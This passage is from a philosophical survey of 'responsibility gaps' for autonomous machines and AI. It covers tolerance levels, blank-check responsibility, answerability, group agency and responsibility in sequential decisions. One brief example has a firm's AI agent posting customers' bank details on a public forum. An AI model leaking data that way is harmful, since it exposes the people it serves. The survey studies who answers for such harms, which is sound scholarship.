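Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) make a more general argument in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that the harm an autonomous machine causes is either blameless or indirectly somebody's fault. If everyone behind the machine took due care, the harm is like the sober driver's accident, and looking for a culprit is a mistake. Otherwise, whoever failed to take due care is the culprit. Either way, no blame is left without someone to bear it.

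Their 2024 paper explains why people nevertheless believe in gaps. Some infer from a terrible outcome that someone must be to blame. Others stop searching once they have cleared the people nearest to the accident, although a negligent engineer may have been nowhere near it. The paper also rejects the worry that people will use machines to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong for that purpose is to blame for doing so. This reply covers deliberate schemers, but it is less helpful with a company that never planned to escape blame and whose departments each checked their own part of the system reasonably well while nobody checked the whole.

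Pessimists can reply that carelessness comes in degrees, and that a small lapse can do enormous harm. If an engineer skips one routine test and six people die, she is to blame, but the blame she deserves seems much too small for six deaths. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that one could define a gap this way, as blame that falls short of the severity of the event, but they argue against the all-or-nothing version, in which nobody is to blame. They also quote the philosopher Christian List, who wrote in 2021 that human responsibility is not guaranteed always to match what we would have assigned to a person who did the same thing as the machine.

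The same disagreement appears over the ferry that sank in 1987. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* counts several people as morally responsible for the sinking and says that the difficulty is working out who was responsible for what. It maintains that finding one responsible person refutes the claim that there is a gap. That is true if a gap means that nobody is responsible at all, but not on Da Silva's definition, which allows for a gap when everyone's shares of responsibility add up to too little.

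Defenders can answer that none of this is unique to machines. Suppose two men drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child. If blame depends only on the choice a person made, the man who killed the child deserves no more blame than the other, and blame for ordinary human wrongs is also often smaller than the harm. If bad luck can add to blame, as some philosophers think, it can add to the engineer's too. But when a machine makes the decision, there is no employee to take part of the blame, as Porter and colleagues pointed out about delegation.

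### Is the idea of a gap incoherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks then argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be to blame for it. Their argument, slightly condensed, is as follows.

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. There is a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
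3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
4. A gap would be a case in which blame is fitting but impossible to attribute, so there cannot be one.

The argument is valid, but the second premise is open to doubt. A bankrupt man who cannot repay a friend still seems to have a reason to repay her. The conclusion also depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. If it is a mismatch between our intuitions and our theories, as Da Silva says, it involves no contradiction, since intuitions can easily call for more blame than the theories allow. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other conceptions of a responsibility gap are useful and say they are concerned only with gaps understood as a shortfall in responsibility.

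They also object to Himmelreich's definition on the separate ground that it compares the machine with a human who did the same thing, which they call the "anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that a machine that lacks moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a toddler does some damage. A pessimist can reply that the drone, unlike a toddler, does a pilot's job, and that the victims' relatives compare it with a pilot because a pilot would have stood trial.

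Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a special gap, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As John Danaher summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a human. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit subject for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame is unfounded. This is close to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's dilemma, but Tigard also stresses that responsibility is a flexible practice with several purposes. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, he says that we often hold people to account because we want them to learn from their mistakes, and not necessarily because they deserve to suffer. An engineer can learn from a death for which she deserves little blame. But this does not show that she deserves more blame, and the dead person's family may want more than for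 her to learn from it.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that our everyday ideas about accountability are robust enough to apply to new technology. They divide the arguments for gaps into those about the unfamiliar ways people cause harm through technology and those about what people can know. Neither problem is new. Doctors prescribed drugs long before anyone understood how the drugs worked, and we could still tell a careful doctor from a reckless one. People who believe in gaps reply that a careful doctor's patient may die too, and that learning machines will make such cases more common.

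Other philosophers think the concept of responsibility itself needs attention. Himmelreich and Köhler treat the gap as a problem of conceptual engineering, which means asking both what our present concept of responsibility implies and which concept we ought to use. Oimann and Tollon likewise locate the problem in how we think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology. They add that the debate has relied too heavily on general descriptions of weapons and cars, when the capabilities of a particular system may affect who is responsible. However, revising the concept so that a commander counts as responsible for a bombing she could not have foreseen does not make it fair to punish her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also consider it unsatisfactory to dismiss the gap as a false problem, a view they call "deflationism".

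*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is not inherent in AI. This is convincing for an army that lets nobody review a weapon's targets, but less so for one that tested the weapon thoroughly and still killed the wrong people.

### Control gaps and tolerance levels

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the concept of responsibility gaps with that of control gaps. A machine has a control gap if its control falls short of the control it ought to emulate, that of an agent who responds to moral reasons. A self-driving car that cannot recognise a person lying in the road has such a gap even if it never encounters such a person. In practice, they judge that a machine has a control gap if it exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable for a machine of its type, and the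 limit may be stricter for machines than for humans.

Enablers have a duty to close these gaps. They could in principle build a machine that is a moral agent. More realistically, they can give operators meaningful human control, add safety barriers, or restrict where the machine works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. If they neglect this duty, they do wrong even before an accident, and they are indirectly to blame for any accident that follows.

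This definition is useful in practice because people can fix a control gap before anyone dies. But a machine with no control gap can still kill someone, and the definition does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

Simpson and Müller approach that question through the "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system is required to be. Their example is a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over it and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after the kind of heavy rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. They describe this failure as outside the tolerance level, meaning that the standard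 did not require anyone to prevent it.

Some products have to be judged by how often they fail. Suppose the standard for the malaria drug mefloquine is that it causes hallucinations in at most one in 1,000 people who take it. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets that standard. If it does, the company is not to blame for them, although Simpson and Müller think it may still owe the patient compensation. They apply the same reasoning to a military robot that attacks, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants. They reject Sparrow's responsibility gap but accept that nobody would be to blame for some of the deaths, and they think using the robot may still be permissible.

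One objection is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept the risk, whereas civilians in a war zone get nothing from the enemy's robots. Simpson and Müller answer that the civilians do benefit if the robots are less dangerous to them than human soldiers would be. They therefore require that the robots expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. Public authorities that fail to regulate the robots may be to blame for the resulting deaths.

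### A system that halves the deaths

Simpson and Müller borrow figures from the philosopher James Lenman that are useful for testing these views. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. A new policy cuts the risk to 1 in a million, so about 20 will die. Suppose that these are road deaths in one year, that the policy replaces human drivers with automated cars, and that 5 of the 20 victims would have died anyway. The change then saves 35 people and kills 15 who would have survived with human drivers.

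Nobody knew beforehand who those 15 would be, and everyone's risk fell by half, so everyone had a reason to welcome the cars. If the makers and regulators took due care, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say that nobody is to blame for any of the 20 deaths. Himmelreich would still hold whoever decided to introduce the cars answerable for the risk.

If, however, a better camera would have prevented 8 of the 20 deaths and the manufacturer put it off to save money, the manufacturer is to blame for those 8. The cars still halve the number of deaths, but the risk is no longer as low as it could be. The manufacturer is still to blame for 8 deaths even if investigators cannot tell which 8 they were, and each family knows only that there was a 40% chance that the camera would have saved their relative.

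A policy that reduces total deaths can also distribute risk unfairly. In another of Lenman's policies, the risk falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but rises to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. About 11 people die, 10 of them from the smaller group, whose members face five times their original risk. If the smaller group consists of wheelchair users whom the cars often fail to recognise, the manufacturer cannot justify the risk to them by saying that 29 fewer people will die overall.

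The pessimist's reply about small lapses also applies to these figures. Suppose an engineer skips a check and raises everyone's risk from 1 in a million to 1.05 in a million. The increase for any one person is only 1 in 20 million, but across the whole population it amounts to one more death. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can say that the engineer is to blame for that death, but not that she deserves as much blame as a death seems to call for.

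Even if nobody skips any precautions, the pessimist can point to a change in the kind of deaths. Suppose that careless drivers caused 30 of the original 40 deaths and the other 10 were pure accidents. With carefully made automated cars, total deaths fall to 20, but all of them are accidents, so the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame doubles.

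## The view that responsibility can be owed or accepted without control

Somebody can accept responsibility for a death even when it is nobody's fault. Several philosophers think that accepting responsibility in this way, or having a duty to, can fill a responsibility gap even though nobody controlled the machine. They disagree about what that person takes on, which might be blame and punishment or only a duty to explain.

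### A blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons, including his claim that someone must be responsible for what happens in a war. But they think he overlooked the possibility that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Before an army deploys autonomous robots, a person of high standing, perhaps a general or the president, could accept responsibility for whatever the robots do. She would need no other connection to a particular killing. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, because a blank check identifies the signer but leaves the amount open.

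Champagne and Tonkens hold that an agreement can connect someone to an act she did not cause, much as the word "chair" refers to chairs only because people treat it as doing so. They admit that scapegoating works in the same way, since a community decides to lay the blame on somebody. The general's case differs because she consents. She knows that the robots may act immorally, nobody forces her to sign, and she assigns the responsibility to herself. If someone does force her to sign, the agreement does not bind her, and that person is arguably responsible instead.

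A general who signs accepts blame for the robots' crimes and may lose her post, pay a fine or go to prison. She also gets the credit if they behave admirably. Champagne and Tonkens see the risk of punishment as a burden that comes with a prestigious office. They point out that a ship's captain already takes the blame for her officers' conduct, even when nobody can trace it to anything she did. The comparison is imperfect because the captain's officers can usually take blame themselves, whereas the general would have to take all of it.

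The proposal has a practical advantage, because a general who may go to prison for a massacre has a strong reason to test the robots thoroughly or not deploy them. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that the army should not use the robots if nobody is willing to sign. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to halt the development of such weapons. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, adds that any pressure on developers has to come before they release an autonomous robot, because afterwards they can truthfully say that nothing they did caused its decision.

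### What a signature cannot do

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that nobody can become blameworthy by agreeing to be. Suppose the robots kill soldiers who are surrendering. If the general was at fault, say because she skipped the tests, she is to blame whether or not she signed. If she was not at fault, blaming her is inappropriate, and her signature cannot change that, just as people cannot make themselves worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. The blank check was meant for this second case, since the first has no responsibility gap.

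Kiener argues that on all the main theories of blame, blame responds to a fault, and that without one we are left with something like sadness or disappointment. Some of these theories treat blame as a judgement, others as an emotion such as resentment, and others as a change in a relationship.

An everyday case supports him. A woman tells a shopkeeper that she will answer for anything her brother does, and the brother then robs the shop. The shopkeeper can reasonably ask her for the money, but he would be wrong to resent her for the robbery itself, because her brother committed it. Although consent can transfer a debt, it doesn't seem to transfer guilt. Someone might reply that signing for dangerous robots is itself reckless. Perhaps it is, but then the general is to blame for recklessly deploying them, and she would be just as blameworthy for that if she had signed nothing.

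Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to the law, which sometimes punishes people without proof of fault. Kiener replies that these offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, unlike a war crime. Although the general could have refused, her consent only weakly justifies harsh treatment, because she gives it once, when she takes the post, and cannot foresee what she will have to answer for. Letting her decide again before each mission would give her a real choice and make the proposal fairer, but she might refuse, and the gap would stay open.

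### When the job depends on it

Champagne and Tonkens describe accepting responsibility as a "nonnegotiable condition" of high office, which raises the question of whether the consent is free. A president's consent probably is, because she campaigned for the job, knew the terms, and can decide not to use the robots once in office.

A nurse is in a different position if her hospital buys a diagnostic program and asks the staff to sign a form accepting responsibility for its output. She has no say in whether the hospital uses the program, and she may lose her livelihood if she refuses to sign. Even if she fully understands the form, she may not be free to refuse it. In that case, by Champagne and Tonkens's rule, her signature would not bind her, and the hospital would be responsible for pressuring her to sign.

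Champagne and Tonkens's proposal concerns people at the top of a hierarchy, and they suggest that frontline soldiers could formally record that they are unwilling to use the robots. An employer who copied the form without these safeguards could easily blame operators for machines they cannot control. Champagne and Tonkens also consider the philosopher David Velleman's point that being given a choice sometimes leaves people worse off. They deny that this must be true of the general. It seems true of the nurse, though, because nobody could hold a refusal against her until the form existed.

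### Promising to answer

Kiener thinks that people can take responsibility at will if this makes them answerable but not blameworthy. On his view, someone who helped to build or use a machine can make herself answerable for the harm it does by declaring that she is, even after the harm has happened. She then owes the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repetition.

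Kiener models taking responsibility on making a promise. David Owens holds that people can bind themselves by promises because it is good for us to have some authority over what others owe us. If a friend has promised to help me move house, I can hold him to it or let him off. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest. A patient whom a surgical robot has paralysed wants to know what went wrong, but he also wants someone to owe him that explanation, so that he can insist on it or waive it. Otherwise he is treated as just another insurance case. If there really is a responsibility gap, someone will owe him that explanation only if they volunteer to take responsibility.

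The volunteer must have been involved. If a stranger claimed responsibility for the operation, the patient might well feel insulted or suspect that the stranger was protecting somebody. Kiener thinks the offer is worth most from people who were close to the harm or whose contribution mattered a great deal. He also thinks volunteering can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it.

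One objection is that no declaration is needed, because the patient's need for an explanation already obliges whoever can give one. Kiener answers that a need does not make anyone responsible, and that an apology from someone who is not responsible only expresses regret. This answer is good as far as it goes, but it makes his own proposal harder to understand. A promise creates a duty for the future, but an apology concerns the past, and a declaration cannot change what anyone has already done.

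Two years later, in *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener wrote that the strongest objection to such views is that responsibility cannot arise just because someone announces it. His new answer was that the announcement does not have to create responsibility, because the people involved were already answerable.

### The lorry driver

This view rests on an example from Bernard Williams's *Moral Luck* (1981). A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. A bystander who sees it may be horrified and sad. The driver feels this too, but he also wishes he had not been the one who did it, and he may want to make amends. Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". If the driver felt only what the bystander felt, most people would think something was wrong with him.

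Williams was discussing feelings, but Kiener uses the case to defend a kind of responsibility that he calls "strict moral answerability". A person has it if two things are true:

1. They caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
2. They had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault. The driver caused the child's death, and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so he owes the parents an answer. He might say only that he did his best, that he failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this answer even if they already know all this, because they are entitled to hear it from him. Unlike someone facing strict legal liability, he can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

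This is an unusual view. David Shoemaker, for instance, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement, so Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable for it.

Kiener's argument begins with a principle from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, but did not, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise, even if he was right to stay at home. The lorry driver was trying to keep pedestrians safe, but a child died, so the next best thing is to answer the child's parents. Telling them that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him would treat them with contempt, on top of the harm he has already done. Kiener offers this as the best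 explanation of the case but says the argument is not conclusive.

The step from the father to the driver is the weak one. The father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver did everything his duty of care required and only the result was bad. A critic can say that nothing remains of an obligation once someone has fully met it. To resist this, Kiener must claim that the driver had a reason not to hit the child as well as a reason to be careful. That is plausible, but Shoemaker could accept it and still deny that the driver is responsible.

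The contempt does not settle whether the driver is responsible either. A police officer who shrugs when she tells the parents about the death is also callous, but she is not responsible for it. Kiener can reply that the parents may ask the driver, but not the officer, to account for his own part in the death. This seems a real difference. Kiener (2025) has since written a book about the puzzle, which he calls the "Lorry Driver Paradox".

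### Too many people to ask

If a blameless driver is answerable, so are many people who work on machines. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer called Carol designs a self-driving car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the car sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

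Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", so each person's share does not shrink when more people are involved. But a person whose work did not contribute to the crash is not answerable for it. If Dan's settings made the car speed up before a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same, only Dan is answerable.

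A real car involves many more people, including testers, interface designers, safety consultants, compliance officers and executives. All of them contribute and have some duty to guard against crashes. On Kiener's view, even someone with a small part has a duty to answer, though it may be weaker. He concludes that AI produces "responsibility abundance", the opposite of a gap.

So many people are answerable that nobody could in practice hold them all to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks volunteers can help with this dilemma. Someone who takes responsibility permits others to hold her answerable, so they do her no injustice by choosing her.

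Other parts of Kiener's account make the dilemma seem less severe. He says that people with more responsibility may be the right ones to approach first, so choosing them would not be arbitrary. He also says that an answer can be very short, so an inquiry could collect hundreds of them. But a family who received 200 statements from people who had all done their best might be no wiser.

The abundance of responsibility also depends on how broadly we describe the harm in the second condition. The argument from foreseeability faced the same difficulty. When the firm's AI agent posted customers' bank details on a public forum, many people had an obligation to guard against a data leak, but perhaps nobody had an obligation to guard against an agent asking strangers for help. If we describe the harm in the narrower way, Kiener's conditions do not show that anyone is answerable.

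A pessimist can also accept everything Kiener says about answerability and still maintain that there is a gap in blame. Kiener replies that people who have a fair way of making each other answer probably don't need blame as well, except where the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is plausible for the crash in the fog, but harder to accept for Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, because if a human pilot had bombed them, nobody would think an explanation was enough.

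### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, also uses Williams's lorry driver, but explains the driver's position as "moral entanglement". People are morally entangled with someone or something else when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. Suppose that a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Although the parents did not pour the gravy, they raised the child, so we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is not hurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they did not understand what being a parent involves.

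Goetze thinks developers stand in a similar relation to their systems. They choose the training data, set the reward function (the score the system learns to increase) and decide when training has succeeded. Their intentions therefore shape what the system does even when they cannot predict it. If an autonomous drone kills a child, its developers may not be to blame, but they should take responsibility, and so should the soldiers and politicians who authorised its use. That could mean apologising, explaining what happened, compensating the family and changing the system, or giving up military work. When a system does good, its developers may take some of the credit, like the parents of an exemplary child.

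This account includes people whom Kiener's conditions do not cover. An employee might apologise for environmental damage that her company caused, even if she had no direct role in it. Goetze holds that strong entanglements oblige people to take responsibility, while weak ones only give them some reason to do so. An entanglement's strength depends on how central the connection is to the person's identity.

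That has the strange consequence that an engineer who is devoted to her work would owe the victims more than a colleague who did the same job for the salary, so engineers could reduce what they owe by caring less. It seems better to say that the duty depends on the person's role and what they did in it, but this is very close to Kiener's view.

The lorry driver is also an awkward case for Goetze, because it is clear what he did. Goetze suggests that the driver is uncertain about what he might have done differently, and is therefore entangled with his own past self. But even if an investigation removed all uncertainty, the driver would still owe the parents more than a bystander does. Kiener's conditions explain why, since they do not depend on uncertainty.

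### Changing the concept of responsibility

Kiener and Goetze keep the ordinary conditions for blame and add another kind of responsibility. A more radical approach is to revise those conditions. Some philosophers rejected the control condition long before the debate about AI. As Goetze recounts, Robert Adams argued that we blame people for involuntary states such as unjustified anger, and Angela Smith argued that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about right and wrong. But a developer may have tried hard to prevent her drone from killing a child, and may be horrified when it does. Smith's theory does not make her responsible for the killing, because it doesn't reflect her judgement.

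Himmelreich and Köhler suggest asking what the concept of responsibility is for, and setting aside whether responsibility gaps exist, because that depends on what we mean by responsibility and control. The concept's functions include giving people what they deserve and giving them an incentive to behave well. We can then ask whether a concept that left no gaps would perform these functions as well as the present one. For example, if we counted deployers as fully responsible for everything their machines do, they would have a strong incentive to be careful, but a careful firm and a reckless one would deserve the same whenever their machines did the same harm. *Find the Gap* gives more weight to the future, and proposes using our practices of holding people responsible mainly to foster more responsible agency in the people behind the machines.

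The usual objection to revising the concept of responsibility is that the revised concept answers a different question. If a couple ask who is to blame for their son's death, a philosopher who redefines blame so that the manufacturer qualifies has not answered them. Goetze raises this objection to Thomas Hellström's idea that robots that learn from rewards and penalties are open to something like praise and blame. Goetze says that retraining such a robot is like retraining a dangerous dog and does not hold anyone responsible. Goetze similarly regards legal liability and professional codes as workarounds, because they identify someone to hold to account without showing that this person is morally responsible.

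Himmelreich and Köhler reply that many concepts are imprecise, and that we can make them precise in different ways while still talking about the same thing. For example, philosophers who disagree about whether free will requires the ability to do otherwise are all discussing free will. This reply is fair when ordinary usage is unsettled, as in the case of a firm that half foresaw some kind of harm. It is less persuasive in the case of an engineer who took every reasonable care. She is clearly not to blame in the ordinary sense, so a concept under which she was to blame would contradict ordinary usage rather than make it more precise.

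We may also be unable to redesign some concepts. Van de Poel, in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, argues that specific concepts can be redesigned but that redesigning generic ones is problematic, partly because they have no well-defined function. Responsibility looks generic by that standard, since it has several functions, and changing it to create better incentives can make it a worse guide to what people deserve. Van de Poel does allow that we can change a generic concept indirectly, by altering the wider set of concepts around it. Adding the concept of strict moral answerability might do this, since it gives the parents of the dead child a name for what the driver owes them that they can use without calling him blameworthy.

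## The view that the organisation or the machine is responsible

After an accident, people often blame a company rather than anyone who works there, and sometimes they blame the machine. If a company or a machine can deserve blame, it may be responsible for a harm even when no individual person is.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contribute a little to a harm. Thompson was writing about public officials, but many people contribute to AI products too. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the causes may include the doctors who labelled old scans, the engineers who trained the model, the manager who decided how suspicious a scan must look to be flagged, and the hospital buyer who chose the program. Each of them may have done a reasonable job.

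In 2007, Philip Pettit described a more extreme version, the "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that Thompson and Pettit both give up too quickly on holding individuals responsible, mainly because of the method they use.

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap for AI reduces to one of two older problems, the problem of many hands or that of whether a collective can be responsible. Llorca Albareda explained in a 2024 summary that which problem applies depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. If it is not a moral agent, or is one that cannot bear responsibility, only people can be responsible, and the problem is how to divide responsibility among them. If it is a responsible moral agent, we should understand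 it on the model of a responsible collective. AI still adds something new on this view, because people now have to answer for huge databases and for the criteria used in training, and because there are so many systems.

Reducing responsibility gaps to the problem of many hands seems incomplete. Suppose a programmer builds a trading agent alone, trains it on data she collected herself, and runs it with her own money. It then trades in a way she could not have predicted and ruins a small company. Only one person is involved, but Matthias's question of whether she had enough control is still open. Such cases are rare, since most people who build agents start with a model that a large company trained.

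### Humans and machines as a team

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents, but denies that they act on their own. As Sebastian Köhler explains in *Instrumental Robots*, Nyholm thinks such machines have "supervised agency", meaning that they pursue goals within rules while some authority can stop them or take over. The machine and its supervisor therefore act together, like a junior and a senior colleague. Because humans start, supervise and manage the work, Nyholm sees much less room for responsibility gaps. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* adds that a person sets the car's goals, even if the car does most of the work.

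Nyholm's argument is less convincing for the bank supervisor who has two seconds to release a blocked payment, because calling the arrangement a collaboration does not give her more time. It could still apply to the managers who set the machine's goals, but then it relies on the same earlier choices as the argument from derivative responsibility.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, start from a similar idea but reach a very different conclusion. Their example is Noah, a boy with a hand-washing compulsion, whose family can try a wristband that measures heart rate and skin conductance and alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists depend on technicians and on data processing they barely understand, and the technicians know little about therapy. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility belongs to the whole network of people and machines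 and cannot be assigned to any of them separately.

Kropp and Renner are right that people in such a network often know too little about one another, and that better coordination would help. But if the wristband made Noah worse, his father would want to know whom to ask, and the answer "the network" would not tell him. They also say that accountability attaches to an agent who must justify what happened, so they still need a way to identify that agent.

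### Firms as agents

The philosopher Christian List argues that some firms are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on both. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. A crowd of pedestrians does not qualify, because treating it as an agent does not help explain what it does.

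*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that responsibility requires more than agency, since many animals are agents but nobody thinks them blameworthy. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also meet the knowledge and control conditions, and be able to judge its choices right or wrong and respond to those judgements.

A well-organised corporation can meet all three conditions. It has compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can put moral reasons to it and get a reasoned reply.

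In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a company can itself be to blame, even though it acts only through its employees. A person's muscles and cerebellum likewise contribute to everything she does, but nobody holds her cerebellum responsible. Employees, unlike a cerebellum, can also be to blame. List accepts that the managers who carried out a decision, the directors who authorised it and the founders who designed the procedures may each bear some responsibility, but he denies that their shares must always add up to the company's.

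Blaming a company can serve a purpose even when none of its members is at fault. Suppose each department of a bank checks its own part of an automated lending system reasonably well, but nobody checks how the parts work together, and the system refuses thousands of sound applications. If only individuals can be responsible, the refusals are nobody's fault. If the bank is responsible, the applicants can resent it and demand an answer from it, and a regulator can fine it or restrict its business without first finding a guilty employee. Blaming the bank is also more accurate, because the refusals resulted from how it divided up the work.

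These advantages do not prove that the bank is to blame. List himself says that we cannot infer that groups are responsible just because responsibility gaps are undesirable. Punishing the bank is also awkward, because a fine takes money from shareholders and employees may lose their jobs, although none of them did anything wrong. It may be fair for shareholders to bear the losses, since they take the profits, but that does not make them guilty.

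List's conditions also imply that a company too chaotic to make moral judgements is not fit to be held responsible, even though people want to blame companies like this. The owner of the ferry that sank in 1987 may have been one. List argues that such a company should never have been allowed to run ferries, and he proposes that regulators license powerful organisations only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. This could prevent future cases, but it does not help the victims of an unfit company that was already allowed to operate.

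### A verdict that most of the committee rejects

A group's decision can differ from its members' opinions even if they all vote honestly. Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether to use a program that sends emergency patients either to a doctor or home. The rule is to use it only if it is accurate enough and nurses can correct its mistakes in time.

| | Accurate enough? | Mistakes correctable in time? | Use the program? |
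|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee votes on the two criteria. Each passes by two votes to one, so under the rule the hospital adopts the program, although Ben and Carla both think it should not. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If the program then sends home a man who is having a heart attack, Ana can fairly be held partly responsible because she supported its use, but it is harder to say what Ben and Carla did wrong.

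With three criteria, a group can reach a conclusion that no member supports, not even one like Ana. In List's example, three judges decide whether a man is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to a different one of these questions and yes to the other two. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the court finds the man liable, although all three judges believe he is not.

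The hospital committee could instead vote directly on whether to use the program. It would then reject the program, even though a majority would agree on each criterion that the program met it, so the committee could not give a coherent reason for its decision. List notes that, in general, a group that wants consistent views on logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each one.

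According to Duijf and Van De Putte, Braham and van Hees argued in 2011 that there is no responsibility gap if members may vote untruthfully. Given how the others voted, Ben could have blocked the program by voting that it was inaccurate, even though he believed it was accurate. This seems a strange way to close the gap, because it holds Ben responsible for answering honestly. It would be more natural to criticise him for failing to point out that most of the committee opposed the program.

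In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees proved more generally that, for a large class of such procedures, the only way to rule out both gaps and fragmented responsibility is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision. They hold responsible anyone who did not do whatever would have been most effective in preventing the outcome, since in a vote hardly anyone can guarantee a result alone. Responsibility is fragmented if different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, Ben might have to answer for the finding that the program was accurate, and Carla for the finding that nurses could correct it.

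A hospital that insists on having one person responsible for every aspect of a decision would therefore have to let that person make it. But dividing the responsibility among several people may be tolerable. The patient's family could ask Ben about accuracy and Carla about staffing, and would probably get better answers than a single director would give.

### Decisions made in sequence

Committee members vote at the same time, but many decisions about AI pass from one person to the next. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study decisions in which each agent acts exactly once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier agents did. On their definition, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did. If γ means that the outcome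 is acceptable and vᵢ stands for the choice of agent i, the condition is

¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ.

The outcome was unacceptable, but given the earlier choices, agent i could have guaranteed an acceptable one, whatever agents i+1 to n chose.

The order in which people act can affect who is responsible. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony or be disqualified. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume. If they dress without consulting one another and all wear different colours, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann dresses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a disqualification. If she dresses first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion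 and consider it undesirable because each man can blame the other.

Changing the order of the decisions doesn't always close the gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board recommends it and the governor then grants it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused too. The governor could not overrule the board. On this definition neither is responsible, and neither would be if the governor decided first.

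*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) proposes a solution based on who could have prevented the gap. If the board had recommended clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner and would have been responsible for refusing. The board is therefore "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death. With more agents there can be third-order responsibility and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents act in sequence and some combination of choices would have avoided the harm, somebody is responsible at order n or lower.

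The proof takes a sequence of choices that would have led to a good outcome and works backwards from the last agent. If everyone except the last agent follows that sequence and the outcome is bad, the last agent could have prevented it and is responsible. If everyone except the last two follows it, the second-to-last agent could have followed it too, and then either the outcome would have been good or the last agent would have been responsible. So the second-to-last agent has second-order responsibility, unless someone is already responsible in the ordinary way. The same step applies to each earlier agent, back to the first.

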